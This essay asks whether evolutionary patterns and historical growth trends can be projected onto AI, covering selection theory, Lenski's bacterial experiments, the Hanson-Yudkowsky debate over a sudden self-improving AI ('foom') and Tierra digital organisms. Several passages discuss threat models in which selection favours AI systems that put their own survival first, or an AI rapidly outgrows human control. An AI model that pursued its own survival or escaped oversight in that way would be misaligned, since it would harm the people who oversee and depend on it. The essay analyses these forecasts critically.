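# Can patterns from the history of evolution be projected onto artificial intelligence?

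## What it means to carry an evolutionary pattern over to AI

In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler ancestors. He treated their usefulness to people as the counterpart to natural selection.

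People now make predictions of this sort about artificial intelligence. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first unless people program them correctly. They contrast his view with that of the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who see no reason to expect such drives in machines that natural selection did not produce. The disagreement raises the question of whether patterns from the history of life hold for AI at all. Forecasters have a strong motive to hope they do, because advanced AI has almost no history to learn from, while life has billions of years of it. But if the patterns do not carry over, forecasts based on them will seem better founded than they are, and people may prepare for the wrong dangers.

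The *substrate* of an evolutionary process is the physical medium in which copying and change take place, such as DNA for bacteria, human brains for songs and customs, and computers for software. *Projection* means inferring that a pattern seen in observed cases will hold in unobserved ones. Carrying a pattern over to AI means projecting it across a change of substrate. This is a much bolder inference than projecting it from finches to sparrows, and it raises an old dispute over whether the past is a guide to something new.

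### Selection without DNA

Much of the case for projection rests on how biologists define natural selection. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while these conditions hold.

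The list does not include DNA. Lewontin noted that the correlation between parent and offspring could arise from genes, other material in the cell or culture. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. His original wording required fitness to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains that it need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, average height rises even if height makes no difference to reproductive success afterwards. Lewontin's later versions require only that the trait be heritable.

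*Substrate neutrality* is the claim that natural selection operates in any medium that meets Lewontin's conditions. The psychologist Donald Campbell was an early advocate. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, count his 1965 essay on social change among the first and most influential applications of Darwinian theory to culture. Campbell used the slogan "blind variation and systematic selective retention" for both biological and social evolution. In the Edge interview *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, the biologist Richard Dawkins said that coded information able to copy itself could be the basis of Darwinian selection wherever in the universe it arose.

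The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the general argument. He described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that works because of its steps and not because of the material that carries them out. In his view, offspring inherit information from their parents, and information survives a change of medium. He gives an example in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). A spy can get the same submarine design to the enemy by smuggling it out on paper, sending it by radio in dots and dashes, or memorising it and walking across the border.

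The argument from substrate neutrality is good, but people sometimes take too much from it. It gives a reason to expect selection wherever the conditions for it hold, but leaves open whether they hold for AI and how closely the details will match biology. In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, Nelson distinguishes two groups of "Universal Darwinists". Some look for close counterparts to biological mechanisms, such as a cultural unit that corresponds to the gene. Others claim only that variation and selection are at work, and allow the details to differ greatly. Substrate neutrality supports this second, looser position.

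### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Suppose that 1% of a population carries a variant that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rival. The ratio of variant to rival starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If $p_t$ is the variant's share after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times 1.1^t$$

To reach 99%, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes $\ln 9801 / \ln 1.1$, or about 96, generations. The variant's share grows slowly at both ends, gaining a tenth of a percentage point in the first generation and more than two points a generation around the middle.

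This calculation doesn't depend on what the population is made of. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 96 generations in 32 hours, while software that goes through one generation a week needs almost two years. Digital evolution may therefore be slower than people commonly assume. A computer can copy a file in moments, but a generation of selection also includes the time it takes for better and worse variants to show their differences, and for someone or something to act on them.

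Large advantages work much faster. In Lewontin's example of evening primroses, pollen carrying one version of a gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over pollen carrying another. If nothing opposes it, that advantage cuts the losing version's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations.

The sum assumes a constant advantage, exact copying and a population so large that luck averages out. Exact copying matters most for AI, and an identity called the Price equation shows why. In the form that Godfrey-Smith uses, the change in the average value of a trait $z$ is

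$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E_w(\Delta z)$$

where $w$ is relative fitness. The covariance term measures selection: it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. With exact copying it is zero.

A consistent difference between parents and offspring can cancel selection altogether. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example about wealth from the philosopher Robert Brandon. In a population of twelve, richer individuals have more offspring and wealth runs strongly in families (the heritability is 0.74), but children tend to be a little poorer than their parents. The two effects balance exactly, so the distribution of wealth doesn't change, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions for evolution hold. A trait in AI models could fail to spread for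 the same reason if users preferred models that had it but each round of retraining weakened it.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) replaced the yes-or-no test with a "Darwinian space", a graph that places populations by how closely they resemble clear cases of natural selection. Its best-known version has three axes: how faithful copying is, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on intrinsic features.

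If copying is too inaccurate, errors destroy useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them, according to Dennett's review. Perfect copying is also a problem because it gives selection no new variants to act on. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they multiply but hardly vary. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour, can be copied between machines with practically no errors. New variants therefore come almost entirely from further training and redesign, whereas new variants of a bacterium come from accidents.

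A fitness landscape is smooth when small changes to an individual make small differences to its success, so a population can improve step by step. On a rugged landscape, populations get stuck on poor solutions. AI development is only partly gradual. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, but developers also replace whole designs at once, and Boudry and Friederich stress these leaps.

Success depends on intrinsic features when individuals do well because of what they are like. When success doesn't depend on such features, the outcome is as good as random, and biologists call the resulting change genetic drift. An AI model that spreads because it writes better code succeeds intrinsically, but one that spreads because its owner made it the default on a popular phone does not, or at least not in the same sense. A count of users doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of success.

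Two further features make AI development less like the clear cases. The first is *directed variation*, meaning that engineers make a change because they expect it to help. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can act on directed variation, though it may then explain less of the result, and the Price equation shows how. If every developer added the same improvement to its next model, the average would rise through the parent-offspring term without any selection. Boudry and Friederich give even more weight to the second feature, which is that people also direct the selection by deciding which systems to release and which to drop. They apply the point equally to AI systems that improve themselves, because a system that plans its successor also uses foresight.

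The other is *horizontal transmission*, the passing of traits between lineages and not only from parent to offspring. AI developers borrow methods from rivals and from openly published models, so lines of descent look more like a web than a tree. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as this borrowing increases. That may be too strong. As they note, bacteria also swap genes across lineages, yet selection on bacteria is strong. But swapping does change which unit to follow. A gene for drug resistance can spread through many strains, and a training technique through many model families, without any single strain or family taking over.

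AI development therefore differs somewhat from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, and the difference can grow or shrink. Godfrey-Smith calls becoming less like those cases "de-Darwinizing". For example, the cells of an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with one another, but they now mostly do not compete, except in cancer.

### Individuals, parents and generations

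Each of these measurements requires first deciding what to count. As Godfrey-Smith puts it, all talk of heritability and fitness requires knowing whether one organism is the parent of another. This is easy to establish for finches, but for AI models there are several reasonable answers, which can conflict.

An *individual* could be a running copy of a model, a particular set of weights, or a whole product line. Suppose model A has a million running copies and two modified descendants, while model B has a thousand running copies and two hundred descendants. Which model is ahead depends on whether we count running copies or descendants. Both counts are valid, but a forecast based on one may fail for the other.

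*Parents* are easy to identify when a developer trains an existing model further, because the new weights come from the old ones. They are harder to identify when a developer trains a successor from scratch and reuses only code, data and lessons learned. Dennett put a similar case to Godfrey-Smith. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced, a program mixes the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. No molecule passes from the couple to the child, Hal. Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal is their offspring, but denied that this makes inheritance a matter of information. Shortly afterwards, the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome, and Godfrey-Smith remarked that it had a "formal" parent and a "material" one. The distinction is useful for AI, because a model trained on another model's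 answers has that model as a formal parent even if the two share no weights.

A *generation* is harder still. Annual plants have generations that start and end together, but humans don't, and Godfrey-Smith argues that for a population like ours the word describes individuals and not the population as a whole. In his example, individuals of type A split in two after one day, and individuals of type B after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. But type A doubles every day while type B grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) per day, so A takes over. AI developers release models on their own schedules, so growth per month is a safer measure than offspring per generation. The one-week generation in the earlier calculation was an assumption, and someone would have to measure the generation time of real models.

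### Four kinds of pattern

"Evolutionary pattern" covers claims that need quite different evidence, and Butler's letter already mixed several of them.

Some patterns are *consequences derived from stated conditions*. In a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith notes that Darwin's summary of his theory generalised about actual species, while Lewontin's is best read as a conditional statement. The 96 generations are a consequence of this kind. They hold for any population that fits the assumptions, so only the fit needs checking. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It shows that if lineages of language models have heredity, variation and selection of a specified sort, competition between them favours models whose representations separate the states of the world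 that their prediction tasks distinguish. Dalla Riva checked parts of the theory on very small models and does not claim to describe the largest commercial ones. Whether real model lineages meet his assumptions is an empirical question.

*Statistical regularities* are patterns that people find by measuring many cases. For example, Butler observed that some early vertebrates were larger than their living relatives and that watches are smaller than the clocks they came from, and he concluded that progress often brings a reduction in size, though the same letter mentions the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship ever built. A regularity may depend on causes peculiar to the cases that produced it. Better measurement of those cases will not reveal this dependence, so measurements in the new substrate are needed.

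Lewontin's conditions are not enough to predict which traits will evolve, because they don't specify what makes one variant outreproduce another. Boudry and Friederich point out that the many dogs bred for meekness and obedience fully meet all three conditions. Whether selection will make AI systems selfish therefore depends on what is doing the selecting. Evolutionary reasoning has produced opposite answers to this question. Sutskever expected systems that put survival first, while Butler expected machines without jealousy, avarice or ambition.

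*Sequences of historical events* are the hardest to project. Butler reasoned that plants had developed from minerals and animals from plants, and that machines came next. We have only one history of life on Earth to examine, so we can't tell a rule from an accident by counting cases. Extending the sequence requires a mechanism that would produce the next step. Butler saw this gap in his own argument, writing that machines would depend on people to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs of their own.

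## The dispute over whether the past is a guide to something new

The strongest argument that past cases may not be a guide to a new one comes from a philosopher who was not writing about evolution.

### Patterns that do not project

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that some observed regularities support predictions and others don't, even when the evidence has the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think other pieces will, but learning that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the other men are.

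Goodman invented the word "grue" to make the point clearer. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds first dug up after that date would be green according to the first statement and blue according to the second.

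Evolutionary patterns have rival descriptions of the same kind. Suppose every lineage that biologists have studied shows some trait. This evidence fits "all evolving lineages have the trait" and "all evolving lineages built from DNA or RNA have the trait" equally well. Studying more finches won't help us choose between them. Goodman advised preferring "entrenched" terms, meaning those that people have already projected successfully many times. That works for "green", but nearly all the successful projections in evolutionary biology went from one DNA-based lineage to another.

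Those lineages are also relatives. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, and they share its basic machinery for reading genes and making proteins. A trait found in eight species may therefore amount to much less than eight pieces of evidence, and statisticians have a formula for how much less. If $n$ observations have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)r\right)$. Independent observations would give $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent observations that would be equally informative, called the *effective sample size*, is

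$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Eight instances correlated at 0.5 provide as much information as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Eighty provide as much as 1.98, and adding more can never bring the total to 2. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The relevant correlation is between lineages on Earth, relative to everything evolution might have produced elsewhere or in another medium, and nobody can estimate it from one planet. It surely also differs between traits. It must be close to 1 for the genetic code, which nearly all organisms inherited unchanged, and lower for wings, which evolved several times.

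The philosopher of biology John Beatty took the objection further in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995). He argued that some generalisations about living things are just mathematics, physics or chemistry applied to organisms, while the rest are distinctively biological and describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different. The second group includes even Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two copies of a gene goes into half of its eggs or sperm. Evolution produced this equal division and can undo it. In some fruit flies and mice, one version of a gene reaches far more than half of the working sperm. If Mendel's rule is a product of history, rules about arms races or body size are unlikely to be more universal.

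Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, replied in 1997 that a contingent rule depends on a non-contingent one. If certain conditions led evolution to produce a rule, then "wherever those conditions hold, evolution will produce this rule" may be true everywhere. I think Sober's reply works, but forecasters could use it only if they knew which conditions mattered and whether AI development meets them.

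### Convergence and the limits on any living thing

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould illustrated the role of contingency in evolution by imagining the tape of life rewound to the Cambrian period, when most animal body plans appeared, and played again. He expected entirely different results. Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, cite his view alongside that of the biologist François Jacob, who concluded that there could be no general law of evolution.

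Simon Conway Morris studied the same Cambrian fossils as Gould but reached the opposite conclusion, citing convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits. He argued that natural selection, physics and chemistry leave only a few workable solutions, so they evolve repeatedly. Camera eyes are the standard example. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, note that these eyes occur in vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, jellyfish and even some single-celled organisms. The brains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for 340 million years and differ greatly in structure, yet both support associative learning and similar kinds of decision-making.

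Convergent evolution partly addresses the worry about sample size, because cases with independent origins are less correlated. Some correlation remains, since animals whose eyes evolved separately, for example, still detect light with related proteins inherited from a common ancestor.

Solé and colleagues therefore look for constraints that would bind any living system, whatever it was made of. One comes from the biophysicist Harold Morowitz. Take a set of $N$ chemicals and let $J_{ij}$ be the net rate at which chemical $j$ turns into chemical $i$. In a steady state no concentration changes, so for every chemical

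$$\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} = 0$$

If anything flows at all, whatever flows into one chemical must flow out into another. Because there are only finitely many chemicals, a path that follows the flow must eventually return to one it has already visited, so any such system contains a cycle. The citric acid cycle, which cells use to extract energy from food, is an example, but the proof doesn't depend on its chemistry.

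They also give weight to predictions that scientists made before the evidence came in. In 1927, for example, 26 years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, Nikolai Koltsov concluded that heredity must depend on giant double-stranded molecules, with each strand serving as a template for a copy. His prediction is more impressive than an explanation made up afterwards, but he was still reasoning about life on Earth, so his success doesn't give us a second case of evolution to generalize from.

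Chance could still play a large part in which proteins evolve. There are $20^{1000}$ possible proteins that are 1,000 amino acids long, a number with 1,302 digits, and the universe will never produce more than a tiny fraction of them. Solé and colleagues reply that evolution doesn't search these possibilities at random. Many different sequences do the same job, and only a small fraction of conceivable protein folds are physically possible, so a population can find new functions without trying every sequence.

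The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A constraint derived from thermodynamics counts as physics in Beatty's division, so he could accept it. It also holds for AI, but it is of little use for forecasting. Hurricanes also have cycles and export entropy, as Solé and colleagues point out, and data centres turn electricity into heat. The patterns that worry people, such as selfishness and deception, are much more specific, and no one has derived them from physics.

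Some more specific patterns do appear in both brains and machines. Solé and Seoane report that when researchers trained artificial neural networks to recognise objects, the activity of some units correlated with that of neurons in the human visual system during the same task. Engineers had borrowed the networks' layered design from neuroscience, so the layers are no evidence of convergence, but nobody specified what the individual units would detect. A plausible cause of the similarity is that both systems process natural images, in which edges are among the simplest and most informative features. The similarity is evidence that a shared task can produce a shared solution in a new substrate, but not that AI will share traits that evolution produced for tasks AI doesn't have, such as finding a mate.

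### Replaying the tape in twelve flasks

In February 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski began a small version of Gould's thought experiment. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain and grew them all in the same broth, which contained only a little glucose. Each day his laboratory moved a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, which allowed six or seven generations a day. Every 500 generations the laboratory froze samples that could later be revived.

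Many of the results support Conway Morris. All twelve populations evolved to grow much faster in the broth than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. All twelve also lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within the first 2,000 generations.

The loss of ribose use in the twelve populations was partly a result of shared ancestry, though it looks like pure convergence. In 2001, Cooper and colleagues traced it to a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes in the ancestor. This DNA made deletions of those genes unusually common, and the deletions were slightly beneficial. Because the populations had all inherited the same tendency to lose these genes, they were not twelve independent tests of what selection would do.

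Citrate gave the opposite result. The broth contained plenty of it as a second food, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations used much of it. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria that could use it appeared in one population, which soon grew far larger.

Citrate use might have arisen through a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in the population where it arose. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested the two explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen samples and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often.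 An earlier mutation had evidently made citrate use more likely to evolve, as Gould would have expected.

But the result also depended on how the experimenters applied selection. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. Under a different regime, the same trait had taken one population 31,500 generations to evolve. Whether an outcome is "contingent" therefore depends on the selection regime, and a forecaster who asks whether a trait is likely to evolve in AI needs to specify that regime.

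The flask experiments with bacteria suggest that improvement in whatever selection rewards is much easier to predict than how it will happen or what side effects it will have. They can't show how far even this holds outside bacteria, though similar experiments with digital organisms can at least remove shared chemistry as a factor.

### Forecasting from cases or from causes

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had much the same dispute about AI itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records their arguments, which took place mainly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and a live debate in June 2011. Their main subject was "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. *Friendliness Factors* (Hanson, 2008) lists conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity",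 the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, but Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea.

The dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting an event from a class of similar past events. For example, someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take would ask how long other kitchen renovations took and ignore the builder's plan. Taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the causes at work in the particular case.

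Yudkowsky granted that each method suits some problems. Where people understand every part precisely, as with the flight of a moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome that has never happened before. Where there are many similar cases and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view does better. But if the underlying causes have changed, people just argue about which past cases count as similar. He thought the best available method then was the "weak inside view", which means looking at the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions.

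His main example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he thought it reasonable to extend the trend to 2015, but not past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because human engineers had produced the trend and their speed of thought was one of its causes. He argued that progress should speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work, though he declined to say by how much.

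Hanson replied that nobody can do without abstractions drawn from past cases. He argued that a feature is not deep or shallow in itself, but should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. A hammer's volume and mass matter when deciding how hard it is to carry, while its length and whether it conducts electricity matter when deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. He added that economists had spent decades testing their abstractions about innovation and growth, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few others had used. Yudkowsky answered that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

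The two men had the same history and disagreed about which description of it to project, which is Goodman's problem again. Hanson was right that causal reasoning also relies on past cases, because we learn how causes behave only by observing them. But Yudkowsky's point about Moore's law seems to me stronger. If we know what caused a trend and know that this cause is about to change, the length of the trend is poor evidence that it will continue. The weakness of his method is that forecasts without numbers are hard to test. He admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which the two methods gave different answers and the weak inside view proved right.

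By Hanson's account, his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson also expected simulations of scanned human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learned from data, not brain simulations or hand-coded programs, which should make us cautious about detailed forecasts by either man's method.

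### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a series of growth modes to estimates of total world output going back two million years, which economists had built largely from population estimates. Within each mode, output doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over. Hanson added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode. The values below come from his preferred model, and each speed-up is one doubling time divided by the next.

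| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | not known | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The industrial figure needs some explanation, since the world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years. Hanson combined an old mode $x$ and a new mode $y$ with the formula

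$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

The change is sudden when $a$ is large, because total output follows whichever mode is larger, but the old mode slows the new one for a long time when $a$ is small. The best-fitting value of $a$ was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry. On this model, industry would not overtake the older part of the economy until 2020, and the 15-year doubling time that Hanson observed was still falling towards 6.3 years.

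He then assumed that the next change would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the growth of brains did, it would end in 2072. Counting the doublings of each mode separately, instead of those of total output, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

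In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argues that machines able to do most mental work could make the world economy double in a fortnight. Improving one industry couldn't do this, because each industry is a small share of the economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Such machines would relieve the shortage of human labour everywhere at once, and factories can produce machines far faster than families can raise and educate workers.

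Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time changed from one version to another. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998 (Hanson 1998), put it between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The 2008 article starts from a 15-year doubling time, applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and arrives at a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The article's range roughly matches the result of starting from the earlier model's 6.3 years instead.

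Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000. World output grew 37-fold over that period. A simpler model, which just added the modes together, forecast 35-fold growth, while the one he preferred forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition about 40 years too late. He concluded that the models were better at estimating growth rates than dates.

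With Hanson's fitted values, the formula implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it only doubled. So the 6.3-year doubling time, on which the forecast of a two-week doubling time depends, already looks too short.

### Would another series give another forecast?

The three speed-ups are a very small sample, and one of them compares the size of animals' brains with the output of human economies. Hanson acknowledged that brain size does not translate directly into output, but included it because an economy could not begin until large-brained animals with hands had evolved. The three cases also follow one another in a single history, so they may not be independent. If they were correlated at 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent cases.

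During the debate, Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Others see a different pattern in much the same data. Open Philanthropy describes continuous acceleration, with the economy doubling faster as it grew larger. On this reading, there were no separate modes and there is no next jump to expect. Hanson compared his models with a curve of this kind and found that the curve fitted much worse, with an average error of 10% against less than 2%. The curve also reached infinity in 2004. But it had fewer adjustable parameters than his models, so we would expect it to fit worse.

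Growth in recent decades also fits poorly with continuous acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next has taken longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend, although that trend would imply enormous acceleration in the coming century.

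The data may not be good enough to choose between these readings. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the animal, hunting and early farming eras "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built a statistical model of the same history, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics probably gave no more insight than informal argument.

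A comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* recommends a simpler check that needs no statistics: listing the past events without the label that groups them, then asking how much they imply about the future one. "There have been three singularities, so expect a fourth" sounds much more persuasive than "People began to plant crops, and later built factories, so self-improving software will make the economy double every fortnight." I find this test useful but not decisive, because a good theory can connect events that look unrelated. Hanson's view that cheap machine labour would remove the main limit on growth is such a theory. Because this is an argument from causes, it could be right even if the series of growth modes were an accident.

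### The forecast in 2026

Hanson's forecast has not come true, but it still could. Two of his possible dates had passed before he finished the paper, and most of the others fall after 2060. In the 2008 article, he predicted that once growth clearly departed from its usual fluctuations, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years. There is no sign of this yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

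However, Hanson suggested that a new mode would first appear as a small part of the old economy that was already growing at something like the new rate, so total output may be the wrong place to look. The AI industry is an obvious candidate. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months and the revenue of AI companies triples each year. Both are growing much faster than the world economy, but more than ten times slower than a doubling every two weeks. Hanson also warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades, and no new mode had followed.

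Yudkowsky's claim was about feedback, and here there is more to measure. He had predicted in 2008 that an AI working on its own improvement would follow a curve that was either flat or explosive, depending on whether the feedback passed some threshold. Cunningham and colleagues work out where such a threshold would lie. They ask when progress would be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. In simplified form, their condition is

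$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability), and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much AI improves when algorithms improve, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort increases when AI improves. The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

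Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1. Data on past models put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points must at least triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to see how close AI is to this threshold: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that another recent Claude model, Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 7-point gain would less than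 double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration, and they think the fourfold figure is an overestimate.

That conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the true figure to be rising. If the entire gain had come from the last 9 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be right at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold when every stage of training is included. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than the calculation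 assumes, the threshold is higher. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The calculation also projects from human research to AI research. To estimate the return on research by AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and computing power can all count towards a single quantity of research effort, which lets them apply historical data, mostly about human research, to AI. Yudkowsky would object that this extends a trend past a change in its causes. Hanson could reply that the calculation needs some number, and that such numbers come from history. I still think this is a better use of the past than extending the series of growth modes, because it shows exactly which quantity has to carry over to AI. AI companies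 could measure that quantity by testing how much each new model speeds up their research.

Growth rates alone won't settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback. Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues expect algorithms, but not the wider economy, to improve ever faster. Yudkowsky could then be right about the feedback even if the world economy never enters Hanson's next growth mode.

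## Self-copying computer programs: Tierra and Avida

Biologists have only one history of life to study. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted another, so he started evolution in a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his system, Tierra, in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

Researchers call such programs digital organisms. They have no DNA and share no ancestor with bacteria, so a pattern that appears in both can't come from common chemistry or common descent. This makes them useful for testing the constraints that Solé and colleagues expect in any living system. But a shared pattern could still come from how people designed the software.

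### How a program copies itself

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Ray simulated the machine partly for safety, because outside it his programs were only data and couldn't spread like computer viruses. Tierra's memory, which he called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions of 32 kinds. He began each run with a single program he had written by hand. This "ancestor" was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself.

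To make a copy, the ancestor searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It reserves a free block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. A "divide" command then gives the copy its own simulated processor. The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later one takes 813 because the ancestor doesn't measure itself again.

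New variants come from errors that Ray built into the machine. The system flips one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also makes rarer changes elsewhere in memory and sometimes carries out an instruction slightly wrongly. If $\mu$ is the chance of an error in each copied instruction and $L$ is the program's length, the chance of a perfect copy is

$$F = (1-\mu)^L$$

At Tierra's error rates, between 92% and 97% of the ancestor's copies are perfect.

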